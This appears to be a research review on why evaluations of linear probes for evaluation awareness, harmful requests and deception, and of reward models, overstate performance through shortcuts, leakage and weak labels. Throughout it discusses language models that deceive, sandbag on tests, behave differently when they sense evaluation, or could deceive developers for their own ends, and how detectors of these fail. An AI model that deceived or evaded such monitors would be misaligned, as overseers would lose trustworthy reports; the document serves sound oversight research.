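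### What the paired probe may have learned

The fall from 94.5% to 7.2% shows that format no longer determines the paired probe's output, but it doesn't show that the probe detects evaluation. All the deployment prompts come from ShareGPT and all the evaluation prompts from four benchmarks, so the source still predicts the label perfectly. The probe may have learned which subjects people raise with chatbots, for example. Devbunova tested the probe on a random 80/20 split, which can't reveal whether it did. A random split can also put a ShareGPT message in the training set and its rewrite, which has the same label, in the test set.

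Devbunova ran both probes on 920 harmful requests from two outside datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench, and both classified every request as deployment. A probe that had learned what benchmarks have in common should have flagged at least some as evaluation. However, Devbunova defines evaluation as testing a model's capabilities, and these requests test its safety, so they may fall outside what the probes should detect.

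The labels are debatable too. An opening line cut from a MuTual dialogue sets no task, so only its source makes it an evaluation. A user's request turned into a four-option exam question would probably look like a test to a person who didn't know its history. The 94.5% is a failure if the claim is that the probe detects a prompt's purpose whatever its format, but much less of one if the claim is only that it detects prompts that look like tests. The results were similar at every layer reported, but they come from a single model of modest size.

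### Earlier evidence that these probes generalise

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, reported that evaluation-awareness probes generalise across datasets. Their best probe came from 203 yes/no questions, such as whether the model was aware of being evaluated. They paired each question with both answers and took the difference between the average activations for the two answers. Because each question appeared under both labels, its format couldn't predict the label in training.

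On a separate set of test and deployment prompts, the probe had an AUC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length alone and 0.598 for a count of special characters. The researchers picked the probe's layer by its AUC on this same benchmark, so 0.816 is probably a little high.

The evidence for generalisation comes mainly from further datasets, nearly all of which have a single label. The evaluation sets consist of maths problems and exam questions, and the deployment sets of everyday instructions and chat messages. A probe that relied on format would do well on all of them. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that prompts classified as tests often had more structure, and that the probe misclassified some users' maths questions as tests. Devbunova's result doesn't refute their claim, because the standard probe was trained on data in which format predicted the label, and theirs was not. But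 their validation sets don't rule out that their probe relies on format.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, defend this kind of probe. They built theirs from 16 pairs of prompts matched in style and content, and it separated real chats from an honesty benchmark with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer of each of six models. They acknowledge that the chats and the benchmark differ in topic, style and length, but argue that surface features are unlikely to dominate the probe because the training pairs were matched. This argument is reasonable for training but weaker as a defence of the AUC, because a direction learned from statements about being tested may also respond to exam-like text, which would raise the AUC on this test data.

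A label that varies within each dataset gives a better test. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it took a prompt for an evaluation. They checked whether ten probes built on the original model could predict the sign from earlier activations. Four of the probes were built from contrasting statements about the setting, and their median AUCs across four datasets were between 0.45 and 0.56. The best of the ten reached 0.661. The probe built from the same 16 pairs that Heidari and colleagues used had an AUC of 0.477 on real chats.

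That probe did reach 0.931 on BBH, a reasoning benchmark. But every BBH prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and this first word alone predicted the section sign with an AUC of 0.973. The sign is also an imperfect label, since the model produced it mostly for exam-style questions and rarely for safety tests, so low scores may partly reflect a mismatch between the sign and what the probes measure.

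### Harmful content and the pattern of a request

Probes for harmful requests have a similar weakness. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on activations from seven language models. When they used one harmful and one harmless dataset, accuracy on a held-out 20% of the prompts always exceeded 98%. They then tested the probes on datasets absent from training. For Llama-3.1-8B, with BeaverTailsEval as the harmful training set, accuracy fell from 99.5% to 86.0% on harmless instructions from Dolly, 41.7% on AdvBench and 29.0% on HarmBench.

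Three further studies examined what the probes had learned. In the first, a Naive Bayes classifier using only counts of words and short word sequences scored between 84% and 100% on the within-dataset tests, mostly above 95%. Vocabulary is therefore enough to separate these datasets, but this result alone does not show that the probes rely on it.

The second study replaced the harmful content of prompts with harmless content but kept their sentence pattern, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A Llama-3.1-8B probe trained on AdvBench and everyday instructions classified 99.5% of its original test prompts correctly, but classified only 20.6% of the cleaned AdvBench prompts as harmless. Across three models and four harmful datasets, the probes flagged between 63% and 92% of the cleaned prompts as harmful.

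In the third study, Wang and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the cleaned prompts to change the pattern as well. The Llama probe then classified 96.0% of the AdvBench prompts as harmless. The researchers also ran probes on the safe prompts in XSTest, which use alarming words in harmless ways, such as asking about killing a Python process. The false-alarm rates were 40% to 80%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes learned sentence patterns and trigger words instead of harmfulness.

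The evidence that the probes rely on sentence patterns is strong, but the experiment leaves out one combination of content and pattern. It includes harmful and harmless content in the original pattern and harmless content in a new one, but no harmful content in a new pattern. If the probes still flagged harmful requests paraphrased in the same way as the harmless ones, they would be detecting content as well as pattern. The cleaning instructions also specified replacements that resembled the original words, such as "book" for "bomb", so some cleaned prompts are odd English unlike either class in the training data.

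When Wang and colleagues asked three of the language models themselves to classify AdvBench and HarmBench prompts, the models classified at least 96.5% correctly. The weakness therefore lies in what the probes learned from these training sets, and better training data might correct it.

### A detection rate of zero

AdvBench and HarmBench contain only harmful requests, so a probe's accuracy on them is its detection rate at a fixed threshold. That rate can fall to zero while the probe still ranks every harmful request above every harmless one. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and on a new dataset the harmful requests score between 0.3 and 0.4 and the harmless ones between 0.1 and 0.2. The detection rate is zero, but the AUC is 1.0, and a threshold of 0.25 would separate the classes.

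One of the probes on Gemma-3-27B caught none of the HarmBench prompts and wrongly flagged 10.2% of the Dolly prompts. At least a tenth of the harmless prompts therefore scored higher than every harmful one, so the AUC between these two datasets could be anywhere from zero to about 0.90. These figures show that the probe failed as a filter at that threshold, but they give little information about how well its scores separated harmful prompts from harmless ones.

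In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest with four language models and set each threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts. On OR-Bench, a separate benchmark, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of toxic prompts at these thresholds. Their AUCs on OR-Bench were between 0.67 and 0.84, so the probes kept much of their ability to rank prompts.

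Developers can test for this problem by choosing thresholds on a different kind of data than they test on. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) does this for a detector of cyber misuse. Its short, harmless prompts unrelated to cybersecurity have nothing to do with coding in the validation set but are all about coding in the test set.

### Balancing a dataset and splitting it

XSTest can also be used to test probes when trigger words are a poor guide to the label. Its 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe prompts share alarming words, so a question about killing a Python process has a counterpart about killing a person. Tsatsos grouped each type of safe prompt with its unsafe counterparts and held out each of the eight groups in turn. The best text-only classifier had an AUC of 0.728, while the probes reached 0.878 to 0.931. Probes can therefore detect more than trigger words, at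 least when those words are a poor guide to the label in the training data.

The probes' advantage over the text classifier was smaller on OR-Bench, where the weakest probe had an AUC of 0.669 and the text classifier 0.640. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful. XSTest balances alarming words across labels, but other cues can still vary with the label, and its grouped split couldn't expose cues that all eight groups share.

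Balancing the data by crossing format with label removes a shortcut, because the format no longer predicts the label, but developers can do this only for features they have thought of. A grouped split can reveal shortcuts they missed, as leaving out a dataset did for prompt-attack classifiers, though it doesn't remove them.

Balancing everything is unrealistic. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that models will exploit ever smaller correlations even after researchers have balanced every word, and that a fully balanced dataset would lose useful information. For instance, requests containing the word "bomb" are probably more likely to be harmful in real traffic, but a probe trained on perfectly balanced data would learn to ignore the word. Results from medicine are also mixed. *When More is Less* (2023) added a second hospital's data to a training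 set and balanced the disease rates between the two hospitals. With the total amount of data held constant, accuracy on the worst-served group of patients still fell in 16% of tasks.

Crossing only the one or two most obvious features with the label is more practical. The training dataset in *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) contains harmful and harmless requests, each in plain and jailbreak-style versions, so a jailbreak style alone doesn't reveal the label. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) describes datasets of paired prompts that differ only in the words that decide the label. Each dataset also has a unit whose examples must all go in the same split.

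Splitting such pairs between training and test can make a score too low. For example, suppose a classifier only copies the label of the most similar training prompt. Under a random 80/20 split, about 80% of test prompts have their partner in training, and the classifier gets all of these wrong because the partner has the opposite label. It guesses on the remaining 20% and gets half of them right, so its accuracy is about 10%. With pairs kept together, it guesses on every prompt and scores 50%, so the split gap is minus 40 points. The same problem occurs in brain imaging, where *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) shows that combining traditional experimental designs with cross-validation can produce accuracies below chance as well as inflated ones.

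## Deception probes: duplicates, templates and scenarios

Examples in deception datasets can share an activation vector, a question, a template, an instruction, a scenario or a way of getting the model to lie, and an evaluator could hold out any of these. In the experiments so far, holding out vectors or questions has lowered scores by at most about 0.02, while testing on a new scenario or a new kind of deception has sometimes lowered them to chance.

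### Duplicate activations and shared questions

In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two copies of each of five open models, one on correct answers to questions and the other on plausible wrong answers, then tested whether a linear probe could tell the two copies' activations apart. Zolfaghari calls the second copy's behavior "synthetic dishonesty" because nothing shows that this copy still knows the right answers. The best probes had an AUC of 1.000 on four models and 0.9997 on the fifth.

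As a control, Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more copies on random subsets of data unrelated to honesty. Under ordinary cross-validation, a probe told these two apart with an AUC close to 1.0, partly because of a leak. Zolfaghari averaged the activations over each text, and short or formulaic answers sometimes gave identical or nearly identical averages. Random folds split some of these duplicates between the training and test sets, so a probe could label test examples by matching them to training examples. Zolfaghari confirmed this by comparing the vectors bit by bit, then kept each cluster of duplicates in one fold.

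The corrected control still had an AUC between 0.99 and 1.00. Fine-tuning evidently changes the activations whatever the training data, and the probe could detect that change without any duplicates. Zolfaghari doesn't report the exact scores before the correction, but AUC can't exceed 1.0, so the duplicates can have added only about 0.01. They could have added far more to the score of a probe that had little other signal to detect.

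Zolfaghari also compared random folds with folds that kept both versions of each question together. Keeping them together lowered the AUC by 0.0192 on Qwen2.5-7B and by less than 0.007 on most of the other models. The small drop makes sense because each question appears once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one, so recognising the question doesn't help predict the label.

Direct comparisons like this are rare for deception data. Research on lies told by people has more evidence about testing on new data, but it doesn't compare two splits of the same examples. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026), a meta-analysis of programs that look for lies in people's words, found that testing on new data lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 points on average. Only 24% of the models it covered had been tested on an independent sample.

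A more important unit in Zolfaghari's data is the fine-tuned copy. All the honest examples come from one copy and all the dishonest ones from another, so splitting by vector or by question leaves both copies in both the training and test sets. Zolfaghari argues that the mark of fine-tuning is largely separate from the honesty signal, because their directions in the activations were almost perpendicular. But the mark that distinguishes the two control copies may differ from the one that distinguishes the honest copy from the dishonest one. A stronger test would be to train several honest and several dishonest copies and hold out whole copies.

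That test might also explain why probes trained on one set of questions had AUCs of 0.91 to 1.00 on exam questions about other subjects but, surprisingly, only 0.52 to 0.59 on reworded versions of questions like those they had trained on. Zolfaghari notes that the copies in the rewording test may have had different fine-tuning settings. If so, the probes may have failed because the copies had changed.

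### Arithmetic problems and their templates

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) compare splits more cleanly in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, although their probes detect errors rather than lies. They inserted a wrong intermediate result into some solutions to multi-step arithmetic problems, then trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether the text so far contained such an error. They made 500 problems by filling 12 templates with numbers, and gave each problem one clean version and one to three corrupted versions.

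With random folds, the AUROC was between 0.991 and 0.997 across five models. Keeping all versions of a problem in the same fold changed each model's score by at most 0.003, and four of the five scores rose slightly.

Grouping could lower the scores only slightly here because each problem appears under both labels, as with Zolfaghari's questions. The probes also made so few ranking errors on unfamiliar problems that remembering problems from training could have raised their scores by less than 0.01.

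The groups were probably too small as well. Each template produced about 42 problems on average, differing mainly in their numbers, so problems from the same template almost certainly fell in both training and test folds. The result therefore rules out only memorised problems, although Goel and colleagues describe it as ruling out memorised templates. A probe may have learned what correct results look like in these 12 kinds of calculation, and only holding out whole templates would show whether it works on other kinds.

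In a harder test from the same study, Goel and colleagues trained the probes on four of the five types of inserted error and tested them on the fifth. The types included results that were off by one, ten times too large or in the wrong unit. The AUROC stayed above 0.91 for every model and every held-out type, so the probes had learned something that the types of error have in common.

Even so, the probes could not predict whether the model's final answer would be wrong (AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53). No split of the error-detection data could have revealed this, because whether the text contains an error is a different label from whether the model recovers from it.

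### Holding out facts but not instructions

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues set out a widely used design for deception probes in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). Bajwa and Poesio applied it to Llama-3.1-8B in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026). They presented each of 306 true statements as the model's answer under both an honest and a deceptive system prompt, the text that sets a model's role before the conversation starts.

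The researchers cut the last five words from each statement, so the model could still have completed it truthfully or falsely, and the probe read only the words that remained. Those words are the same in both versions, so any difference in their activations must come from the system prompt. They interpret this difference as the model's intent to deceive.

When Bajwa and Poesio tested the probes on the 20% of facts they had held out, three of their five designs had an AUROC of 1.000. But the test used the same two system prompts as training.

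To measure how much each of these choices matters, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B with different instruction pairs, training facts, layers and ways of selecting words, then tested them on three deception datasets. The choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUC, while the choice of training facts explained 2.5%. On Llama-3.3-70B the shares were 71.0% and 4.5%. These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor, but the difference is very large. A split by fact therefore tests a probe on new facts, which hardly affect its performance, but not on new instruction pairs, which affect it most.

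Nyoma (2026) gives a small example of the same problem in *Rift*. Nyoma asked a 1.5-billion-parameter model about 12 facts in each of geography, science and history. The honest prompts were short, direct questions, while the prompts for lies all used one role-play template that invited the model to play a fiction game. A probe trained on any one subject had an AUC of 1.000 on the other two. Nyoma acknowledges that a probe that detected only the template would have scored the same. Format alone could similarly explain the scores of evaluation-awareness probes.

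Nyoma then added a second way of eliciting lies, a bluffing game in which the model had to make the user believe something false. To compare models with different internal dimensions, Nyoma described each activation by its similarity to the activations for 48 neutral prompts. Probes transferred to a different model family had a mean AUC of 0.933 when the role-play template stayed the same. Changing the type of lie prompt as well lowered the mean to 0.821, a drop of about 0.11.

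Some signal survived the change, but part of it may reflect something other than deception. Both lie prompts describe a game and ask for a falsehood, and they are longer than the honest questions. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length, transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly zero, although transfer between Qwen and a third family persisted. Nyoma could not determine whether length or the padding itself caused the drop.

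### Moving to another scenario

Tests on separately built datasets change the instruction and the scenario together. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B from two studies. Bajwa and Poesio trained on the instructed facts described above, and for each test set the table gives the result of the best of their five designs. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained on Roleplaying, a set of scenarios that give the model's character a reason to lie.

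| Training data | Test data | AUROC | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed facts | New facts, same instructions | 1.000 | Bajwa and Poesio |
| Instructed facts | AI Liar | 0.992 | Bajwa and Poesio |
| Instructed facts | Roleplaying | 0.706 | Bajwa and Poesio |
| Roleplaying | Insider Trading Confirm | 0.874 | Yoo and Skapars |
| Roleplaying | Insider Trading Report | 0.706 | Yoo and Skapars |
| Roleplaying | Sandbagging | 0.606 | Yoo and Skapars |

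The probe's score barely fell on AI Liar, even though the dataset's 27 scenarios were not in the probe's training data. This is probably because AI Liar was constructed in the same way as the training data. Each scenario has an honest and a deceptive version with exactly the same answer, and only the information in the system prompt makes that answer honest or deceptive. In Roleplaying, the two versions have the same system prompt and different answers. A probe that had learned to detect traces of the system prompt would therefore do well on AI Liar and no better than chance on Roleplaying. How the researchers created the difference between honest and deceptive examples seems to matter more than whether the scenario is new.

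The size of the drop may also depend on the model. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also trained a probe on instructed facts, using Llama-3.3-70B, and Bajwa and Poesio cite its AUROC of 0.964 on Roleplaying. Bajwa and Poesio attribute the difference to model size. This is plausible, but they did not run the larger model themselves, and the two studies differ in other ways, such as how they chose the layer.

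Yoo and Skapars investigated why their probes transferred poorly. Probes trained within the three target datasets scored between 0.869 and 0.950 in five-fold cross-validation, so the activations did contain a usable signal. The two Insider Trading datasets centre on one simulated trading job, so random folds there test probes on new answers to a situation they saw in training. These results left open whether a probe could have found the signal from the Roleplaying data alone.

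To find out, they reduced the activations to 100 principal components, the directions along which the Roleplaying activations varied most. They then searched for a small set of these components that worked well on the target dataset, while training the probe's weights only on Roleplaying. With about 15 components, the AUROC on Insider Trading Report rose from 0.706 to 0.929. On Sandbagging, where the model deliberately underperforms on a test, it rose from 0.606 to 0.832.

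This search used labelled examples from the target, so the higher scores don't estimate performance on an unseen scenario. They do show that the Roleplaying data contained a signal that transfers, and that the ordinary probe relied on other cues. When a language model chose the components from Roleplaying examples, without seeing the target, the scores were 0.881 on Insider Trading Report and 0.662 on Sandbagging. So better training could have closed most of the gap on Insider Trading Report, but this method closed little of the gap on Sandbagging.

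Natarajan and colleagues tried to close the gap by changing the instructions. Their standard probe, trained with a general instruction pair, had an average AUC of 0.689 across the ten datasets, with a range of 0.374 to 0.984. The highest was on a game from *Liars' Bench*, a collection of lying scenarios that Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues published in 2025. The lowest was on part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. An AUC of 0.374 means the probe usually gave the honest answer the higher deception score. In one case, it flagged a truthful reply from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson, a role that called for protecting the company.

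The researchers then wrote instruction pairs for specific types of deception, such as concealment, bluffing and lying under pressure, along with pairs that varied the general wording. The best single pair, which they chose using samples from three of the datasets, raised the mean AUC by 0.032. Choosing the best type-specific pair for each dataset raised the mean by 0.108 and the lowest score from 0.374 to 0.697.

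The gain of 0.108 is an upper limit, because the researchers chose each pair by its score on the same data they report. To check how much of this was luck, they chose the best of 16 probes on a random half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. The chosen probe came first again in 45% of cases, compared with 6.25% by chance. The choice is fairly stable, but it requires labelled examples of the type of deception being detected. In a test on synthetic data, the researchers matched probes to 16 types of deception in advance. The matched probe beat the standard one on 12 of the 16 types, but it was among the best three on only eight. A developer who knows what kind of deception to expect can probably gain something from a matched probe, though less reliably than the 0.108 implies.

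### Deception without an instruction

A model that deceives its users in practice will usually do so without being told to. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) compared spontaneous and instructed deception in Llama-3.1-70B. The instructed prompts told the model to answer honestly or deceptively, while the spontaneous prompts gave it only a reason to deceive. In one spontaneous prompt, the model compiles safety logs for a factory that will face heavy fines if it reports an injury.

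Probes trained on instructed deception had an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out instructed examples and 0.918 on spontaneous ones. Probes trained on spontaneous deception scored 0.981 on spontaneous examples and 0.999 on instructed ones. The 0.918 is probably too high, because Luikham picked the layer and word position that scored best on the spontaneous data. At two earlier layers, the same design did no better than chance.

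The gap was much wider when the probes had to classify the type of deception. Probes trained on instructed examples correctly identified 16.4% of spontaneous fabrications and 39.3% of spontaneous omissions, compared with 92.5% and 77.1% for probes trained on spontaneous examples.

Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so probes trained on it generalise better. Part of the asymmetry may be that the instructed test set is easier, since the spontaneous-trained probes did better on it than on their own kind of data. The labels also differ in quality. The instruction determines the label for instructed examples. A language model labelled the spontaneous ones, and it agreed with a human rater on only 82% to 85% of a sample of responses. Errors in those labels would lower any probe's score.

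A test set that contains both instructed and spontaneous deception can also hide a failure on the rarer kind. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports results for detectors on Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. In the held-out data for the larger model, only 122 of the 2,928 deceptive responses were spontaneous, meaning the model had not been instructed to deceive. The detectors ranked instructed deception above truthful responses 90% to 100% of the time, but they did so for spontaneous deception only 53% to 72% of the time.

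Suppose a detector scores 0.99 on the instructed cases and 0.53 on the spontaneous ones. With the 70B model's mix, its overall score is about 0.97, even though it performs close to chance on the cases that matter most. Grouping the split by prompt would leave this average nearly unchanged, but reporting the two kinds of cases separately would show the poor performance on spontaneous ones.

### When the labels may not mark deception

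All these comparisons assume that the examples labelled deceptive really are. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can label with confidence. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. A false statement is not enough to establish this. For example, a model fine-tuned to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice may be following a learned reflex, without trying to mislead Alice.

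Role-play makes the labels harder to trust. In one MASK prompt, the model is a secret service agent who knows of a security breach, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that it was, but also described its posture, voice and facial expression, as a story would. MASK would label the answer dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was in this situation. It may have been writing fiction, and an author who writes a lying character isn't deceiving the reader.

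A prompt may also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept answering as Qwen and was hard to persuade otherwise, so its claim to be Qwen may not have been a lie. When MASK prompts gave Gemini a false identity, asking it to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. Two prompts that assign a false identity can therefore need different labels.

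An early version of one *Liars' Bench* dataset, since revised, had a similar problem. The user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses and said that a correct answer would help to build a biological weapon. Gemma 3 often chose a wrong option, which counts as a lie, but then told the user it had done so on purpose, which a model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to do.

If these objections are right, a grouped split cannot fix the evaluation. If every "deceptive" example is a model speaking as a lying character in a story, a probe that detects only such characters will score well on every held-out group, like the probe that recognised only multiple-choice questions. Its scores won't show whether it would detect a model that deceives its developers for its own ends.

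One response is to test only the narrower claim that a probe detects lies, meaning statements the model believes to be false. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) points out that many probes presented as deception detectors were in effect trained as lie detectors. Lies are also easier to elicit than strategic deception. But evaluators would still have to establish what the model believes, and a lie detector could miss deception by omission, which need not involve any false statement.

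Another response is to take labels from the model's written reasoning, which sometimes includes a stated intention to deceive. Smith and colleagues consider this sound for current models but incomplete. Every deceptive example in such a test set would contain a written plan to deceive, so a probe could succeed by detecting the plan. Holding out scenarios would not reveal this, and the probe might miss a model that deceives without writing down a plan.

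Smith and colleagues accept that probes trained on simple lies may turn out to detect strategic deception, but they object that nobody can check this without trustworthy examples of strategic deception. To get better labels, they recommend changing the scenario in small ways and watching how the model responds. For instance, if the model stops lying when the listener already knows the truth, that is some evidence that it was trying to influence the listener's beliefs.

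## Reward models: shared prompts and shared generators

An evaluator can split a reward model's preference pairs by group, keeping together pairs that share a prompt, a prompt source, a generator (the model that wrote the responses) or an annotator (the person or program that chose the better response).

A familiar prompt reveals less about the label here than in the example of the 40 templates, where every prompt from a template had the same label. The label of a preference pair depends on the two responses, so a reward model that has memorised the prompt still has to rank responses it hasn't seen. A familiar generator can reveal more. Suppose model A's responses beat model B's in 80% of pairs, in both the training and the test data. A reward model that has learned only to recognise A's style scores 80% on these pairs, even if no prompt appears in both sets, but only 50% on pairs where both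 responses come from A.

Real datasets mix these units. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, list the sources of the 81,973 pairs on which the developer Skywork AI trained two reward models:

| Source | Pairs | Generator | Annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie Pro (Llama 3.1) | 29,682 | Llama 3.1 70B | ArmoRM |
| Magpie Ultra | 27,785 | Llama 3.1 405B | ArmoRM |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
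| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | People and six language models | People |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | Eight language models | People |
| Two smaller Magpie sets | 2,072 | Llama 3 70B and 8B | ArmoRM |

ArmoRM, a reward model, labelled 73% of the pairs. If a developer splits the data only by prompt, ArmoRM's labels appear in both the training and test sets, and its mistakes count as correct answers in the test set. Holding out everything it labelled would leave only about 22,000 pairs for training.

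Filtering the data can also inflate a score. When Liu and colleagues filtered WildGuardMix, they kept only the adversarial pairs that an earlier version of their reward model had ranked correctly. A similar model would therefore do very well on a held-out part of this subset, whichever unit the developer used to split it.

### The Skywork overlap

In October 2024, the larger Skywork model ranked first on RewardBench, then the standard benchmark for reward models. RewardBench has 2,985 items, each with a prompt, a better response and a worse one. While Skywork's researchers were writing their report, the RewardBench team told them that the training data shared prompts with the benchmark.

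Nathan Lambert of that team, posting as natolambert, published the search script in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*. The script compares the two datasets' prompts, ignoring the responses, and reports a match when two prompts share any seven-word sequence (a 7-gram). It matched 5,402 training prompts to 673 benchmark prompts, about 23% of the benchmark.

Nearly all the matching training prompts came from Magpie Ultra. Liu and colleagues removed those 4,957 pairs and retrained both models. The RewardBench score rose from 92.5 to 93.1 for the model built on Llama-3.1-8B and from 93.8 to 94.3 for the one built on Gemma-2-27B. If the overlap had inflated the scores, removing it should have lowered them.

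One likely reason the scores didn't fall is that the shared prompts came without the benchmark's labels. Llama 3.1 405B wrote the responses in the training data and ArmoRM ranked them, while RewardBench has its own responses and labels. Training on a shared prompt may help a reward model a little, for example by exposing it to the topic, but it doesn't reveal which of the benchmark's responses is better.

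The overlap also had little room to raise the scores. Lambert counted 673 matched benchmark prompts, 530 of them in the mathematics and code subsets, which make up the Reasoning category. After the removal, the models scored 96.7 and 98.1 in that category, so the overlap could have added at most about three points there, or less than one point to the overall score, which averages four categories.

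The removal eliminated 92% of the matching training prompts, but 460 benchmark prompts still had a match, because one remaining training prompt is enough to produce a match. Liu and colleagues therefore also trained on a version of the data without any matching pairs. The scores were almost identical, so the remaining matches were probably not inflating them.

None of this explains why the scores rose. Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the removed pairs expressed preferences that conflict with RewardBench's, although they saw no obvious difference when they inspected the prompts. Chance is at least as plausible. A later report on Skywork's second generation of models, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gives scores for the original and cleaned models on six more benchmarks. The table shows how much each score changed after the removal:

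| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | +0.6 | +0.5 |
| RewardBench 2 | −1.3 | −0.5 |
| PPE Preference | +0.1 | +3.3 |
| PPE Correctness | +2.2 | +1.8 |
| RMB | −2.6 | −0.1 |
| RM-Bench | −7.1 | −0.9 |
| JudgeBench | +0.9 | +1.3 |

Changes of half a point are small compared with most of these. The researchers report one retrained version of each model, and they used a validation set to decide when to stop retraining, which may have differed from the original procedure. The overlap seems to have had no measurable effect on the RewardBench scores, and the small rise is weak evidence that the removed pairs were harmful.

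The number of matching prompts is a poor guide to score inflation. Preference 700K, an older and larger training set, contained 15,349 prompts that matched 800 benchmark prompts. Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on it, also from Llama-3.1-8B, and the model scored only 86.9.

### What the generator passed on

To create a Magpie dataset, researchers give a chat model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model writes a prompt. Lambert had not expected such a dataset to contain benchmark prompts. He suspects that Meta had trained Llama 3.1 on some of them, since part of RewardBench comes from another benchmark, LLMBar, which had taken prompts from the popular training set Alpaca. The model would then have reproduced them from memory.

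Nobody has confirmed this route for each prompt. If it is right, the overlap arose without anyone copying benchmark prompts into the training data. Holding out whole source datasets would not have prevented it, because Magpie Ultra and RewardBench are different sources. A search for shared text can find such overlap even when the origin of the prompts is unknown.

The same subset also had a flaw in its responses, which searching the prompts could not find. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the rejected responses in Magpie Ultra consistently contained a stray chat-formatting marker, while the preferred ones did not. The rejected responses also tended to run over several turns of conversation, while the preferred ones tended to stop after one. The subset still made up about 30% of the Skywork data after the matching prompts were removed.

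A reward model could rank all of these pairs correctly using only the marker. It would still score 100% on held-out prompts, because the marker appears whatever the prompt. Holding out the whole subset would expose the shortcut, provided the other sources lack the marker. Chen and colleagues dropped the subset from their own training data.

Results from the second Skywork report suggest that the flaw mattered. A reward model trained only on Magpie Ultra scored 68.1 on RewardBench, while one trained only on Magpie Pro, with responses by Llama 3.1 70B, scored 87.7. ArmoRM labelled both datasets, but they also differ in size and generator, so the marker may not account for the whole difference. Still, Magpie Ultra's responses came from a larger Llama model, and it is hard to see why they would otherwise make such poor training data.

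The same experiment, which covers 39 existing datasets, shows how much a shared source of prompts and annotators can raise a score. PPE Preference consists of votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. The two reward models trained on Chatbot Arena votes had the best scores on it, 69.4 and 67.1, compared with 65.5 for a model trained on all the datasets combined. But they scored only 74.5 and 75.0 on RewardBench, where many others exceeded 80. A model trained on HelpSteer2, which was also annotated by humans but not by Chatbot Arena's voters, scored 61.5 on PPE Preference.

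The advantage could come from similar prompts, similar voters or both. Whether it counts as inflation depends on what the score is meant to measure. A developer who wants to predict the votes of Chatbot Arena users should train and test on those votes, but the resulting score is weaker evidence of how well the model will judge safety or mathematics.

### Deleting an irrelevant instruction

Outsiders cannot search for overlap when a developer keeps the training data private. In July 2025, Skywork released a second generation of reward models that led on seven benchmarks, but kept the training data private. The strongest model was built on Llama-3.1-8B, and its name ends in "40M", after the size of the data pool. It was trained on 26 million curated pairs, plus others that the researchers had first discarded and then reused with the labels reversed.

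In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (2025), Zhilin Wang devised an indirect test. The 154 knowledge questions in JudgeBench, one of the seven benchmarks, all end with the same instruction to repeat the letter of the chosen answer five times. Wang deleted this instruction from the prompts and the repeated letters from the responses. Each response still stated its answer elsewhere, so a reward model that judges content should have been nearly unaffected.

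| Reward model | Original accuracy | After deletion | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second generation, Llama 3.1 8B, 40M | 80.5% | 66.9% | 13.6 |
| Second generation, Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 70.1% | 4.6 |
| Second generation, Qwen3 8B | 69.5% | 63.6% | 5.9 |
| First generation, original data | 58.5% | 53.0% | 5.5 |
| First generation, cleaned data | 59.7% | 53.9% | 5.8 |

Wang concludes that the 40M model is substantially more overfitted to this part of JudgeBench than the other models are. The model in the second row is the best comparison because it has the same base and was trained on the same curated pairs. The additional data put the 40M model almost six points ahead of it on the original questions, but after the deletion the 40M model was about three points behind.

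The evidence is suggestive but limited. The 13.6-point drop on 154 questions is a net loss of 21 correct answers, compared with 7 for the second model. Wang gives only these net changes. If many verdicts flipped in both directions, the difference of 14 answers could be partly due to chance.

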